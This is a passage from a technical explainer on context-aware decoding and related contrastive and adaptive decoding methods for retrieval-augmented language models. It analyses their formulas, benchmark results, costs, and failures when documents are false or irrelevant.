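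Unlike the score in contrastive decoding, the CAD formula keeps p_full as a factor, which gives some protection against absurd tokens. Suppose the runs with and without the document gave "NetMessage" the same tiny probabilities that the expert and the amateur gave it, respectively. Its product at α = 1 would be about 0.0001, compared with 1.6 for "three". At α = 2 it would be about 4.2, compared with 6.4 for "three", so the protection weakens quickly as the contrast gets stronger.

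Image generators had already used the same formula. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of it to remove. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) made one prediction with a label, such as the name of a dog breed, and one without it. They multiplied the first by 1 + w and subtracted w times the second, so w corresponds to α. They had to train their model with the label sometimes missing. Language models need no such training, because they can already continue a text whose beginning has been cut off.

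In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), Sanchez, Fan and colleagues applied guidance to language models, keeping only the last token of the prompt in the run without context. At a strength equivalent to α = 0.5, this raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on LAMBADA from 73.6% to 81.3%. On TriviaQA, where the models were given no document, accuracy fell for all four sizes of LLaMA.

| Method | What differs between the two distributions |
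|---|---|
| Mutual-information decoding | Whether the message is present |
| Coherence boosting | Whether the distant text is present |
| Contrastive decoding | The size of the model, and in the main experiments also the length of the prompt |
| Context-aware decoding | Whether the document or other chosen context is present |
| Classifier-free guidance | Whether the label or prompt is present |

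### The original experiments

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models: two sizes each of OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 was the only family trained to follow instructions. The researchers set α to 0.5 for summarizing news articles and to 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on two datasets in which the context conflicts with what a model is likely to have memorized. NQ-Swap consists of Natural Questions documents in which Longpre and colleagues had replaced the answer with a different one. MemoTrap consists of instructions to end a proverb with an unusual word. One prompt is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "early", followed by "Better late than". Ordinary decoding gave "never" and CAD gave "early". For the run without context, Shi and colleagues removed the instruction rather than a document, so MemoTrap measures whether CAD makes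 a model follow instructions.

The table gives exact match for the larger model in each family, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD.

| Model | MemoTrap | Unaltered Natural Questions | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

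CAD nearly quadrupled LLaMA 30B's score on NQ-Swap, but FLAN-T5 still scored about twice as high with ordinary decoding. Instruction training therefore seems to have mattered more than the decoding method, although FLAN-T5 had also trained on Natural Questions. CAD slightly lowered FLAN-T5's score on the unaltered questions, which Shi and colleagues attribute to that training. The model had already memorized many of those answers, and CAD subtracts part of the support that comes from memory.

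The other three models also improved on the unaltered questions, where the document had not been changed to contradict a memorized answer. Part of their gain on NQ-Swap may therefore come from answering more directly from documents in general, rather than from overriding memorized answers.

Shi and colleagues also compared OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The gains on both conflict tests generally grew with size, though the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 18.1 points at 13 billion parameters to 14.3 at 30 billion. They took the growth as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. Whitammer and colleagues had found that larger models needed less boosting, but they tested on LAMBADA, whose passages don't contradict what the model has memorized. A larger model can use distant text better and still have stronger memories to override.

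For summaries, Shi and colleagues measured overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L) and used a classifier, FactKB, to estimate whether the article supported the summary. Both scores rose for all eight models on both news datasets. LLaMA 30B's FactKB score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, which has one-sentence summaries.

### What an improvement shows about ordinary decoding

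Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for the conflict tests, so CAD could change the chosen token only if the context had raised the new token's log-probability by more than the old one's. When CAD corrected an answer, the context had therefore already shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change the output without CAD. For LLaMA 30B, this must have happened on at least 28% of the NQ-Swap questions, because that was the net gain in exact match.

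Shi and colleagues describe the problem as insufficient attention to the context. CAD, however, changes only how the program uses the model's output probabilities, not how the model processes the document.

The summary results are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues sampled the summaries. They used top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the no-context run spreads its probability evenly over many words, dividing by p_none has little effect, and CAD mostly raises p_full to the power 1 + α. This makes probable tokens more probable, as does lowering the temperature, the number by which the program divides all logits before softmax. With an even p_none and α = 0.5, CAD would be identical to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.67.

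Lowering the temperature can increase a model's use of context without a second run. Whitammer and colleagues counted tokens with a probability of at least 20% given the full text but less than 5% given only the previous 20 tokens. These made up 4.03% of human text and 3.28% of text sampled from GPT-2 Large. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raised the model's share to 4.15%, though the text also became more repetitive. Adding coherence boosting to top-p sampling raised the share from 3.62% to 3.98%. Comparing CAD with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature would show how much of CAD's improvement in summaries depends on the second run.

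### The cost of a second run

CAD needs two predictions for every token, but the second input is shorter because it lacks the document. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, estimated the amount of computation by counting the tokens that the model processes. With |c| tokens of context, |x| of question and |y| of answer, the totals are

ordinary decoding: |c| + |x| + |y|,

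CAD: |c| + 2|x| + 2|y|.

For a 1,000-token document, a 20-token question and a 100-token answer, CAD processes 1,240 tokens instead of 1,120, an increase of 11%. But the measured time per token on one graphics card rose by 83%, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds. A model can read a whole document in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, and CAD doubles the work at each step of the answer. Processing both inputs together would save time but use more memory.

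Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance improved their models about as much as doubling the number of parameters. The two approaches need roughly the same amount of computation when the model is running.

CAD also needs the model's token probabilities. Shi and colleagues note that companies offering a model through an online interface may not release its logits, in which case CAD can't be applied directly. A list of the most probable tokens helps only partly, because PMI can be highest for tokens that are improbable without the context, and the list may leave these out. Whitammer and colleagues tested GPT-3 through an interface that returned the top 100 tokens, but a list of that length would have omitted "Natasha", which ranked 3,358th with the short context.

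With a chat model, the experimenter must also decide what replaces the document. *PrefixNLI* (2025) kept the instruction to summarize in both runs and replaced the article with "Text omitted" in the run without context. CAD then boosts only the effect of the article, because both runs contain the instruction.

### Later tests

Xu repeated the news experiments with eight models, including newer ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. With α = 0.3, the FactKB score rose for all eight on XSum, by about eight points on average. On CNN/Daily Mail, it rose for six models and fell by half a point or less for the two FLAN-T5 models.

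Xu also tested summaries that answer a particular question. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the average FactKB score from 89.1 to 93.3 but lowered ROUGE-L from 24.0 to 23.1. Xu suspects ROUGE-L fell because the reference answers are heavily reworded, so staying close to the source doesn't bring a summary closer to them.

In 2025, He and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind CAD, applied CAD to Llama 3.1 8B. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with five retrieved passages each, the model gave 56.2% of the expected answers with CAD and 52.5% without it. CAD also raised the F1 score from 13.5 to 17.5 on QAMParI, whose questions have many correct answers. On a test of naming people born in a given place, 63.6% of the model's claims were correct with CAD and 65.9% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The team also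 trained its own model to keep to the supplied claims. Without a second run, this model did better on all three tests, scoring 61.5% on ASQA, 22.6 on QAMParI and 86.0% on the birthplace test.

*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested CAD on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The scores below come from automatic checks of whether the source supports the text.

| Task | Ordinary decoding | CAD |
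|---|---|---|
| XSum, summaries | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| TofuEval, summaries | 59.8 | 83.2 |
| CLAPNQ, long answers | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| ExpertQA, long answers | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| HAGRID, long answers | 57.6 | 58.2 |

The gains were large for summaries and small for long answers, and CAD took twice as long as ordinary decoding. It also lowered exact-match scores on all three sets of short factual questions. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) examines this kind of failure. Adaptive versions of CAD, such as those compared in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), are meant to reduce it.

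Chen, Wang and Hu instead trained a small model to favour the document and used it to adjust the large model's logits when the two models' predictions differed strongly. The method scored 87.4 on XSum and took less time than ordinary decoding, because the small model also drafted tokens for the large one to check.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, tested an even simpler method, which adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source and needs no run without the context. On XSum, it gave Llama 3 8B a FactKB score of 66.3, compared with 45.8 for CAD, and it also beat CAD by a wide margin for the two other models. A high FactKB score therefore doesn't require comparing two runs, and may partly reflect reuse of the article's words. CAD did better on NQ-Swap, where Mistral 7B answered 50.1% of questions correctly with CAD and 36.1% with the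 fixed bonus, which raises the logit of the substituted answer no more than that of any other word in the document.

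## When does amplifying the context make answers worse?

CAD boosts whatever the document made more probable, whether or not the document is true. When the newer model is given the page that omits Argentina's 2022 win, the probability of "three" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of "two" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary decoding still outputs "three", but CAD with α = 1 outputs "two" with a probability of 0.80, just as it outputs "three" for the older model given the correct list.

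CAD can also produce a wrong answer when the document is right and the model already knows the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with or without the document. The document also mentions a name, and raises that name's probability from 0.001 to 0.05. The right answer has a PMI of zero because the document didn't change its probability, while the name became 50 times as probable. At α = 1, CAD multiplies each answer's probability with the document by the ratio of its probabilities with and without it. This gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the right answer and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for the name, so CAD outputs the name.

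In *ADACAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) asked how many steps the CN Tower has, and CAD produced a sentence about Brendan Keenoy, who holds the record for climbing them and whom the passage also mentions. They also tested CAD on 500 questions from Natural Questions, after editing each document to contain the answer that Llama 3 70B gave without the document. Ordinary decoding scored 88.2% on these documents and CAD scored 64.0%. When the documents contradicted the model's memory instead, CAD raised the score from 51.6% to 79.6%.

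### Mixing the runs and going beyond them

Jiang and colleagues place CAD in a larger family of methods, which all combine the two runs as

q(y) ∝ p_none(y)^(1−τ) × p_full(y)^τ.

Setting τ to 0 gives the no-context run, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding with the document. Values in between mix the two runs, which Jiang and colleagues call interpolation. Values above 1 extrapolate, as CAD always does, because it sets τ to 1 + α.

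Interpolation and extrapolation each provably solve an optimization problem. Interpolation gives the distribution closest to p_none, in KL divergence, among those within some fixed distance of p_full. Extrapolation minimizes KL(q ‖ p_full) − η KL(q ‖ p_none), where τ = 1/(1 − η). The subtracted term rewards distance from the no-context distribution, and at α = 1 it has half the weight of the term that keeps q close to the full-context distribution. Extrapolation therefore penalizes answers that the model's memory supports, even when the memory is right.

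For any two answers, let ℓ be the log-odds of the first against the second. The log-odds in the combined distribution are

ℓ(τ) = (1 − τ) ℓ_none + τ ℓ_full,

a straight line in τ, which crosses zero at τ* = ℓ_none / (ℓ_none − ℓ_full). For "three" against "two" in the older model, ℓ_none is −2.08 and ℓ_full is −0.22, so the crossing is at about 1.12. This is the same threshold as the α of 0.12 at which CAD starts to print "three".

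The line also shows when extrapolation can change a greedy choice. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the token with the highest full-context probability. Another token can overtake it above τ = 1 only if that token's log-odds against it are negative at τ = 1 and rising, which means they were even lower at τ = 0. Any token that CAD picks instead of the ordinary choice therefore ranked below that choice both with and without the context. Such a token is the right answer in the older World Cup model, but it can also be a stray name from the document.

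Extrapolation can improve the choice of answer only when the model still ranks the wrong answer higher after reading the context. Jiang and colleagues' formal definition of a correction case excludes this situation. It requires the no-context run to rank the wrong answer higher and the full-context run to rank the right one higher, which puts the crossing between 0 and 1. Ordinary decoding already gets such a case right, and extrapolation only widens the lead. Yet they argue, in designing their own method, that correction needs extrapolation. Their experiments use a looser definition, in which the model is wrong without the document and the document is correct. The older World Cup model meets only the looser definition, because it still prints "two" after reading the list.

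### Setting the strength token by token

A fixed α treats every question as an equally serious conflict. Several methods instead set the strength from the two distributions at each token.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced COIECD. The method compares each token's surprise when the document is present, −log p_full(y), to the entropy of the no-context run, which is that run's average surprise. A token whose surprise is far from the entropy counts as conflicting and gets the CAD formula. For other tokens, the formula starts from p_none instead of p_full. With α = 1, which Yuan and colleagues used, this gives p_none × (p_full / p_none) = p_full, which is ordinary decoding with the document. At that setting, COIECD switches between ordinary decoding and CAD, and never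 shifts predictions towards the model's memorized knowledge.

The entropy cancels out of COIECD's test because Yuan and colleagues pass the differences through softmax before setting their limits, and the entropy is the same for every token. The test therefore depends only on the full-context run. With their settings, COIECD applies CAD to the leading tokens if at least two have more than a quarter of the highest probability. If one token is far ahead, it keeps its ordinary probability. This may be why COIECD didn't lower FLAN-T5 3B's score on Natural Questions as CAD did. Ordinary decoding scored 46.0%, CAD 38.9% and COIECD 48.8%.

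Wang and colleagues' method, AdaCAD, sets α at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs, measured in bits. In the World Cup example, α is about 0.095, which raises "three" from 0.40 to 0.44 and lowers "two" from 0.50 to 0.46. The shift is in the right direction but too small to change the answer. For long texts, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3, because the divergence tends to be low over the first few tokens.

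With Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD scored 62.3% on NQ-Swap, compared with 47.8% for ordinary decoding and 77.9% for CAD. On TriviaQA, AdaCAD scored 82.5%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary decoding and 40.2% for CAD. Averaged over the five question-answering datasets other than NQ-Swap, AdaCAD was within 0.7 points of ordinary decoding for all four base models. Its advantage over ordinary decoding in question answering therefore came almost entirely from NQ-Swap, where false answers are inserted into the documents.

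Wang and colleagues also tested ConfCD, which sets the strength, α, by confidence. If the highest probability is greater with the document than without it, α equals the highest probability with the document. Otherwise α is one minus the highest probability without it, which gives 0.2 in the World Cup example. CoCoA, a 2025 method by Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, combines a divergence between the runs, the change in entropy, and the lead of the top token in the run with the document. According to Jiang and colleagues, CoCoA's published formula interpolates, but its public code adds a contrast term and fixes the mixture, so that τ is always 1.5. Results from that code are therefore poor evidence about the published method.

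Jiang and colleagues propose adaptive regime routing, which can move in either direction. Let s be the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. The method then sets

τ = 1 + s if the highest probability in p_full exceeds the highest in p_none,

τ = 1 − s otherwise.

In the World Cup example, the highest probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the context includes the list. The method therefore shifts the output towards the model's memory, with τ at about 0.905, and gives "two" a probability of 0.54 and "three" 0.36. This result is further from the right answer than that of ordinary decoding. The table applies each method to both versions of the example.

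| Method | τ | Older model, correct list | Newer model, page omitting 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | "two", wrong | "three", right |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | "three", right | "two", wrong |
| COIECD, α = 1 | 2 for both answers | "three", right | "two", wrong |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | "three", right | "two", wrong |
| ConfCD | 1.2 | "three", right | "two", wrong |
| AdaCAD | 1.095 | "two", wrong | "three", right |
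| Adaptive regime routing | 0.905 | "two", wrong | "three", right |

Every method gets exactly one of the two columns right. Adjusting the formulas would not change this, because the columns contain the same probabilities with the two answers exchanged. A method that uses only those probabilities must switch answers in both columns or in neither.

### Correction, resistance and agreement

Real questions are less symmetrical, so a rule might still do well on average. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. For each model, they drew 400 cases each of correction, resistance and agreement. The false documents replace the answer with another of the same type; one names Lyon as the capital of France. All four base models answered "Paris" without that document. With it, they answered "Lyon" under ordinary decoding and all four earlier contrastive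 methods.

The table gives exact match for two of the base models as τ rises. The rows above τ = 1 are CAD.

| τ | Llama 3 8B: correction | resistance | agreement | Qwen2.5 7B: correction | resistance | agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 71.0 | 92.5 | 6.0 | 36.5 | 81.3 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 85.5 |
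| 0.75 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 3.5 | 87.0 |
| 1 (ordinary) | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| 1.25 | 44.5 | 1.5 | 41.5 | 77.5 | 0.5 | 73.5 |
| 1.5 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 | 58.5 | 0.3 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Adaptive routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Extrapolation lowered even the correction scores of all four base models, including the two not shown (Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B), at every α that Jiang and colleagues tried. In resistance cases, the four models scored between 1.0 and 5.3 with ordinary decoding, at most 3.3 with CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD or CoCoA, and between 15.8 and 33.3 with adaptive routing.

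Oddly, the test behind these resistance scores told models to answer "using only the references listed below", but marked them wrong when they followed that instruction and replied "Lyon". NQ-Swap instead counts the false answer in the document as correct. Copying the document therefore gives CAD a high score on NQ-Swap and a resistance score near zero. Jiang and colleagues did not test adaptive routing on NQ-Swap, where shifting answers towards memory should usually lower the score.

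The overall average can also be misleading, because memory is right in two of the three equally weighted cases. Llama 3 8B averaged 61.7 with adaptive routing and 61.5 without any documents, while Llama 2 13B averaged 64.9 and 62.8. The other two models give better evidence for the method. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, averaged 63.3 with routing, 58.8 with ordinary decoding and 49.5 without documents.

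Whether routing is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered correction by 3.75 points and raised resistance by 14.75, so among conflicts it would improve results overall if more than about 20% of the documents were false. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, it lowered correction by 17.8 points and raised resistance by 10.5, so more than about 63% would have to be false. Routing also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on Natural Questions, where the documents contained the right answers, from 60.4 to 48.4.

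The method's results also depend on how it sets the strength. With a constant strength of 0.5, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B averaged 59.9 and lost most of its gain over ordinary decoding. A strength based on KL divergence kept most of the gain, averaging 62.1. All three versions could move towards memory or extrapolate away from it, so comparing them doesn't show whether extrapolating helps. A version that could only move towards memory or stay with ordinary decoding would test this.

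### Overlong, cut-off and broken answers

Llama 3 8B's correction score was higher at τ = 0.75 than with ordinary decoding. Its memory was wrong on nearly all of these questions, so mixing in the no-context run can't have supplied the answers. Mixing probably raised the score by making the replies shorter, since exact match counts a right answer inside a longer sentence as wrong.

A model ends its answer by choosing a special stop token, which has a probability like any other token. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has just written the correct answer. With the full context, it gives stopping a probability of 0.6 and continuing 0.3. Without the context, it gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The document therefore raised the odds of continuing from 1:18 to 1:2, a factor of nine, and CAD with α = 1 multiplies the odds by nine again. Continuing is now 4.5 times as probable as stopping, although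 stopping was more probable in both runs.

In one of the agreement cases, Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B which country has the most pyramids. The model answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the document. The copied sentence still contains the answer, so part of the fall in exact match overstates the harm to a reader.

Qwen2.5 7B instead stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Sargasso Sea" to "Sargasso". By Jiang and colleagues' formula, this requires the document to have raised the odds of stopping, because extrapolation penalizes whatever the no-context run favours. They suggest that the no-context run put a lot of probability on stopping and that extrapolation amplified it, which is inconsistent with the formula.

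Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores, copyright notices and fragments of instructions. These outputs resemble the "NetMessage" error. Contrastive decoding prevents that error with a plausibility cut-off, which the CAD formula lacks.

### Why did the first study find gains?

Shi and colleagues found that CAD with α = 1 improved most of their models on unaltered Natural Questions. Later studies that also used α = 1 and questions from Natural Questions often found large losses. The table gives exact-match scores.

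| Model | Tested by | Ordinary decoding | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Shi and colleagues | 22.3 | 33.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | Yuan and colleagues | 19.7 | 29.2 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | Shi and colleagues | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | Yuan and colleagues | 46.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Yuan and colleagues | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Wang and colleagues | 44.3 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Jiang and colleagues | 46.5 | 30.4 |
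| Llama 3 8B | Wang and colleagues | 44.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Jiang and colleagues | 31.6 | 14.8 |

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues tested three models under the same conditions, and CAD helped OPT, made almost no difference to Llama 2 and harmed FLAN-T5. In the table, the two large gains came from the models that scored lowest with ordinary decoding. A weak model often ranks the right answer just below a wrong one, and extrapolation can correct that. A stronger model already gives most of the right answers it can produce, so most changes make its answers worse.

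But CAD's effect on Llama 2 13B ranges from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 16.1, so the choice of model can't fully explain the differences. The experimental conditions clearly also differed, since FLAN-T5 3B scored 81.8 with ordinary decoding in one study and 46.0 in another.

The prompts are one likely cause. Wang and colleagues put the document before the instruction, while Jiang and colleagues put it after. In the full-context run, both teams told the model to use only the references, but in the no-context run they told it simply to answer the question. CAD therefore amplified the effects of both the document and the changed instruction, including any effect on the answer's length and form.

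Exact-match scoring could also make a change of wording look like a loss of accuracy. In Jiang and colleagues' three-state test, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored below 3 with every decoding method because it answered in full sentences. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, GPT-4o judged the answers and could accept a correct one in different words, but CAD still lowered Llama 3 8B's score on Natural Questions from 67.4% to 51.0%. Wording alone therefore doesn't explain the fall, though unsupported additions may account for some of it, since GPT-4o was instructed to reject answers that contained them.

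Lowering α doesn't remove the problem either. Wang and colleagues chose the best α for each of five datasets using 500 training questions, and the chosen values were 0.25 or 0.5. With these settings, CAD averaged 59.2% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 62.9% for ordinary decoding.

The original gains seem real for the older base models, since Yuan and colleagues found a similar gain with OPT, but they are a poor guide to newer models. None of the later studies ran the first LLaMA models with their own prompts, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

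### Deciding whether to contrast at all

Several methods published in 2026 try to avoid changing answers unnecessarily. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* uses the term "neutral regression" for cases where a model answers correctly without a document but incorrectly with one that is consistent with the correct answer. The method first checks whether the document is informative, and if it isn't, the model answers without it. Otherwise the method uses ordinary decoding with the document, and applies a contrast only when the result is uncertain. In its tests, the method prevented neutral regression and kept the accuracy gains from helpful documents. However, a false document can change an answer as much as a true one, so checking for informativeness doesn't protect against false documents.

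Dynamic cognitive reconciliation decoding uses a small classifier to choose between ordinary decoding and CAD. The classifier uses the model's attention weights to predict whether the document conflicts with the model's memory. If it predicts a conflict, the method applies CAD with an adjustable strength. The method never falls back on the model's output without the document, so it is designed to make models follow documents even when they are false. With Llama 3 8B, it averaged 77.1% over six datasets, compared with 67.7% for ordinary decoding and 60.2% for CAD. Three of the six datasets count the document's answer as correct even when it is false.

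A good part of the improvement came from the classifier. On one of these datasets, Llama 2 7B scored 81.1% with it and 71.5% when the choice was random. But the classifier needs training examples, and scores fell by up to 4.3 points when these came from a different dataset. The formula for the strength also looks wrong as printed. It was meant to strengthen the contrast when the model attends too little to the document. But its "contextual fidelity" score rises as the model attends less to the document and more to its own output, and a higher score weakens the contrast.

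Sui, Xu and colleagues proposed evidence-guided decoding in *ECD* (2026). The method always interpolates between the model's outputs with and without the document, using a weight between 0 and 1 that rises when the document makes the model less uncertain. They argue that probabilities alone are a poor measure of certainty. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 82, 80 and 77, but the method counts the higher set as stronger evidence. Its uncertainty score therefore combines how widely the model spreads its prediction with how low the 25 largest logits are.

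A theoretical objection to this is that standard training scores a model only on its probabilities, which don't change when all the logits rise by the same amount, so the score doesn't tie the logits' overall level to knowledge. The level might still be informative in practice, and the results are encouraging. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, the method scored 62.2% when the document contained the answer, compared with 62.5% for ordinary decoding. When Sui and colleagues supplied the tenth-ranked search result as an irrelevant document, the method scored 45.2%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary decoding.

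The same model scored only 36.5% without a document, so the method did better than either run alone. Some of the tenth-ranked documents may have been relevant. On NQ-Swap, evidence-guided decoding did about as well as ordinary decoding and worse than CAD, as expected, since it never extrapolates.

### Can confidence show which source is right?

Most of these methods treat a concentrated prediction as a sign of a reliable source. One reason to expect this to work is that a model that doesn't know an answer tends to spread its probability over many candidates, and a document that supplies the answer concentrates it. Jiang and colleagues compared several signals for separating correction from resistance. Checking whether the top token differed between the runs with and without context did barely better than chance, because it differs in both cases. Comparing the runs' highest probabilities or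 their entropies worked clearly better.

The confidence signal fails when the less reliable source is also the more confident one. The older World Cup model gave "two" a probability of 0.8, and its confidence came from training data that were once correct. Sui and colleagues also note that outdated knowledge can make a model confidently predict a wrong answer. A false document can do the same, since the model only has to copy a plainly stated answer. Even with adaptive routing, the four base models gave the right answer in at most a third of the resistance cases, although they had known it beforehand. Choosing the more confident answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy in ClashEval, so confidence carries some information, but too little to settle an individual conflict.

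Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate confidence that a document contains enough information from confidence in the next token. They first ask the model whether each retrieved document is sufficient to answer the question, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get a score. At every generation step, they add a score for how concentrated the next-token prediction is with that document. They then contrast the predictions made with a high-scoring document with those made with another document, rather than with no document. The contrast is stronger when the two documents' scores are further apart.

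To test dual-confidence decoding, the researchers built a benchmark from 568 invented facts about companies, such as how far a supermarket had reduced its food waste. The models can't have memorized these facts. Each question comes with four documents: one correct, one containing misinformation, one out of date and one that doesn't answer the question. Dual-confidence decoding had the best average score of the methods compared across this benchmark and standard ones, and its largest gains were on this benchmark.

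Neither score measures truth directly. The false and outdated documents also contain complete answers, so the model can reasonably judge them sufficient and copy from them with confidence. Only the date shows that a document is outdated, so recognizing that a newer one has replaced it requires comparing their dates, but the sufficiency score is calculated for each document separately.

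## Does the run without context show what the model remembers?

CAD and similar methods subtract the no-context distribution, p_none, because they treat it as the model's memory. Experimenters make the same assumption when they call an answer memorized because the model gave it without a document. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes an empty context as the standard test of a model's internal knowledge, but concludes from earlier work that there is no single correct way to evaluate that knowledge. The no-context run can miss memorized facts and produce correct answers that the model hasn't memorized. Memory may also work differently when the prompt includes a document.

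### Facts that a prompt fails to elicit

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models two documents with incompatible answers and studied which document the model's answer came from. For example, one document dates the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. A model might pick a document because it already remembered that answer, so Assefa and Cho also asked their main model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, the questions without documents. In 1,386 cases, the answer without documents matched the true answer 175 times and the false one 34 times. It was ambiguous 46 times and matched neither answer 1,131 times. They call this check "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge".

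That caution is justified because Assefa and Cho used one neutral prompt and compared each reply with a list of accepted wordings. They would count a fact as unknown if the model worded it differently or would have recalled it only when asked another way. Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments show how much the wording can matter. The 34 matches with the false answer cause the opposite problem. If the model later gives that answer with the documents present, it may be repeating its own error rather than following the false document.

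The closed-book reply is still a useful proxy for what the model remembers. Assefa and Cho found a signal inside the model that was stronger when two documents contradicted each other than when they agreed. If memory had caused this difference, it should have shrunk on questions where the model remembered neither answer. They checked the closed-book replies to a smaller set of questions by hand, and the difference remained on the 55 where the reply matched neither document.

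Many closed-book prompts also invite the model to abstain. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use records of earlier work on particular websites, told models to reply "UNKNOWN" instead of guessing, and the best model got 14.1% right without the records. Telling models not to guess keeps out lucky guesses, but it also hides facts that the model could have given with less than full confidence. Some of these facts show up in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The older World Cup model prints "two" without a document, but it gives "three" a probability of 0.1.

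Asking in several ways helps only if the rule for combining the answers is sensible. Suppose a prompt elicits a known fact 70% of the time, a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and the replies to three prompts are independent. Counting a fact as known if any reply is right would include 97% of the known facts but also 58% of the unknown ones. Requiring three right replies would include only 1.6% of the unknown facts but just 34% of the known ones. Jiang and colleagues require three matching results and drop the mixed cases, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out facts that the model recalls only some of the time.

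A model may answer correctly without context even if it never memorized the fact. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked some questions about invented organisms and found that models could sometimes infer the answer from the name. For instance, a model could guess that a "dogcat" resembles both a dog and a cat. No training text contains facts about dogcats, but a closed-book test would count the answer as parametric knowledge.

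### Irrelevant text can suppress recall

A model that can recall a fact without context may fail to recall it when a document is present. Cheng and colleagues tested this by taking questions that each model had already answered correctly and asking them again with one to four irrelevant passages of a similar kind. For example, a question about who wrote *The Program* might come with passages about Anna Todd and Cormac McCarthy, who are also authors. The model could choose the right answer, a wrong answer or "unknown".

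All the prompts told the models to use their own knowledge, but with different emphasis. The table gives the percentage of "unknown" answers on a set of factual questions.

| Model | Told to combine the passages with its own knowledge | Told that the passages are insufficient | Told to state its own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
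| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

Under the first prompt, five of the six models answered "unknown" about half the time or more, although the passages contradicted nothing they had memorized. (Cheng and colleagues report that models disregard their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases, but that figure covers scientific questions in general, not irrelevant text alone.) Some of the original right answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were only two real options. But guessing can't explain why the "unknown" answers nearly disappeared when models had to state their knowledge first. Most of the facts were probably still available, and the models had tried to answer from the passages instead.

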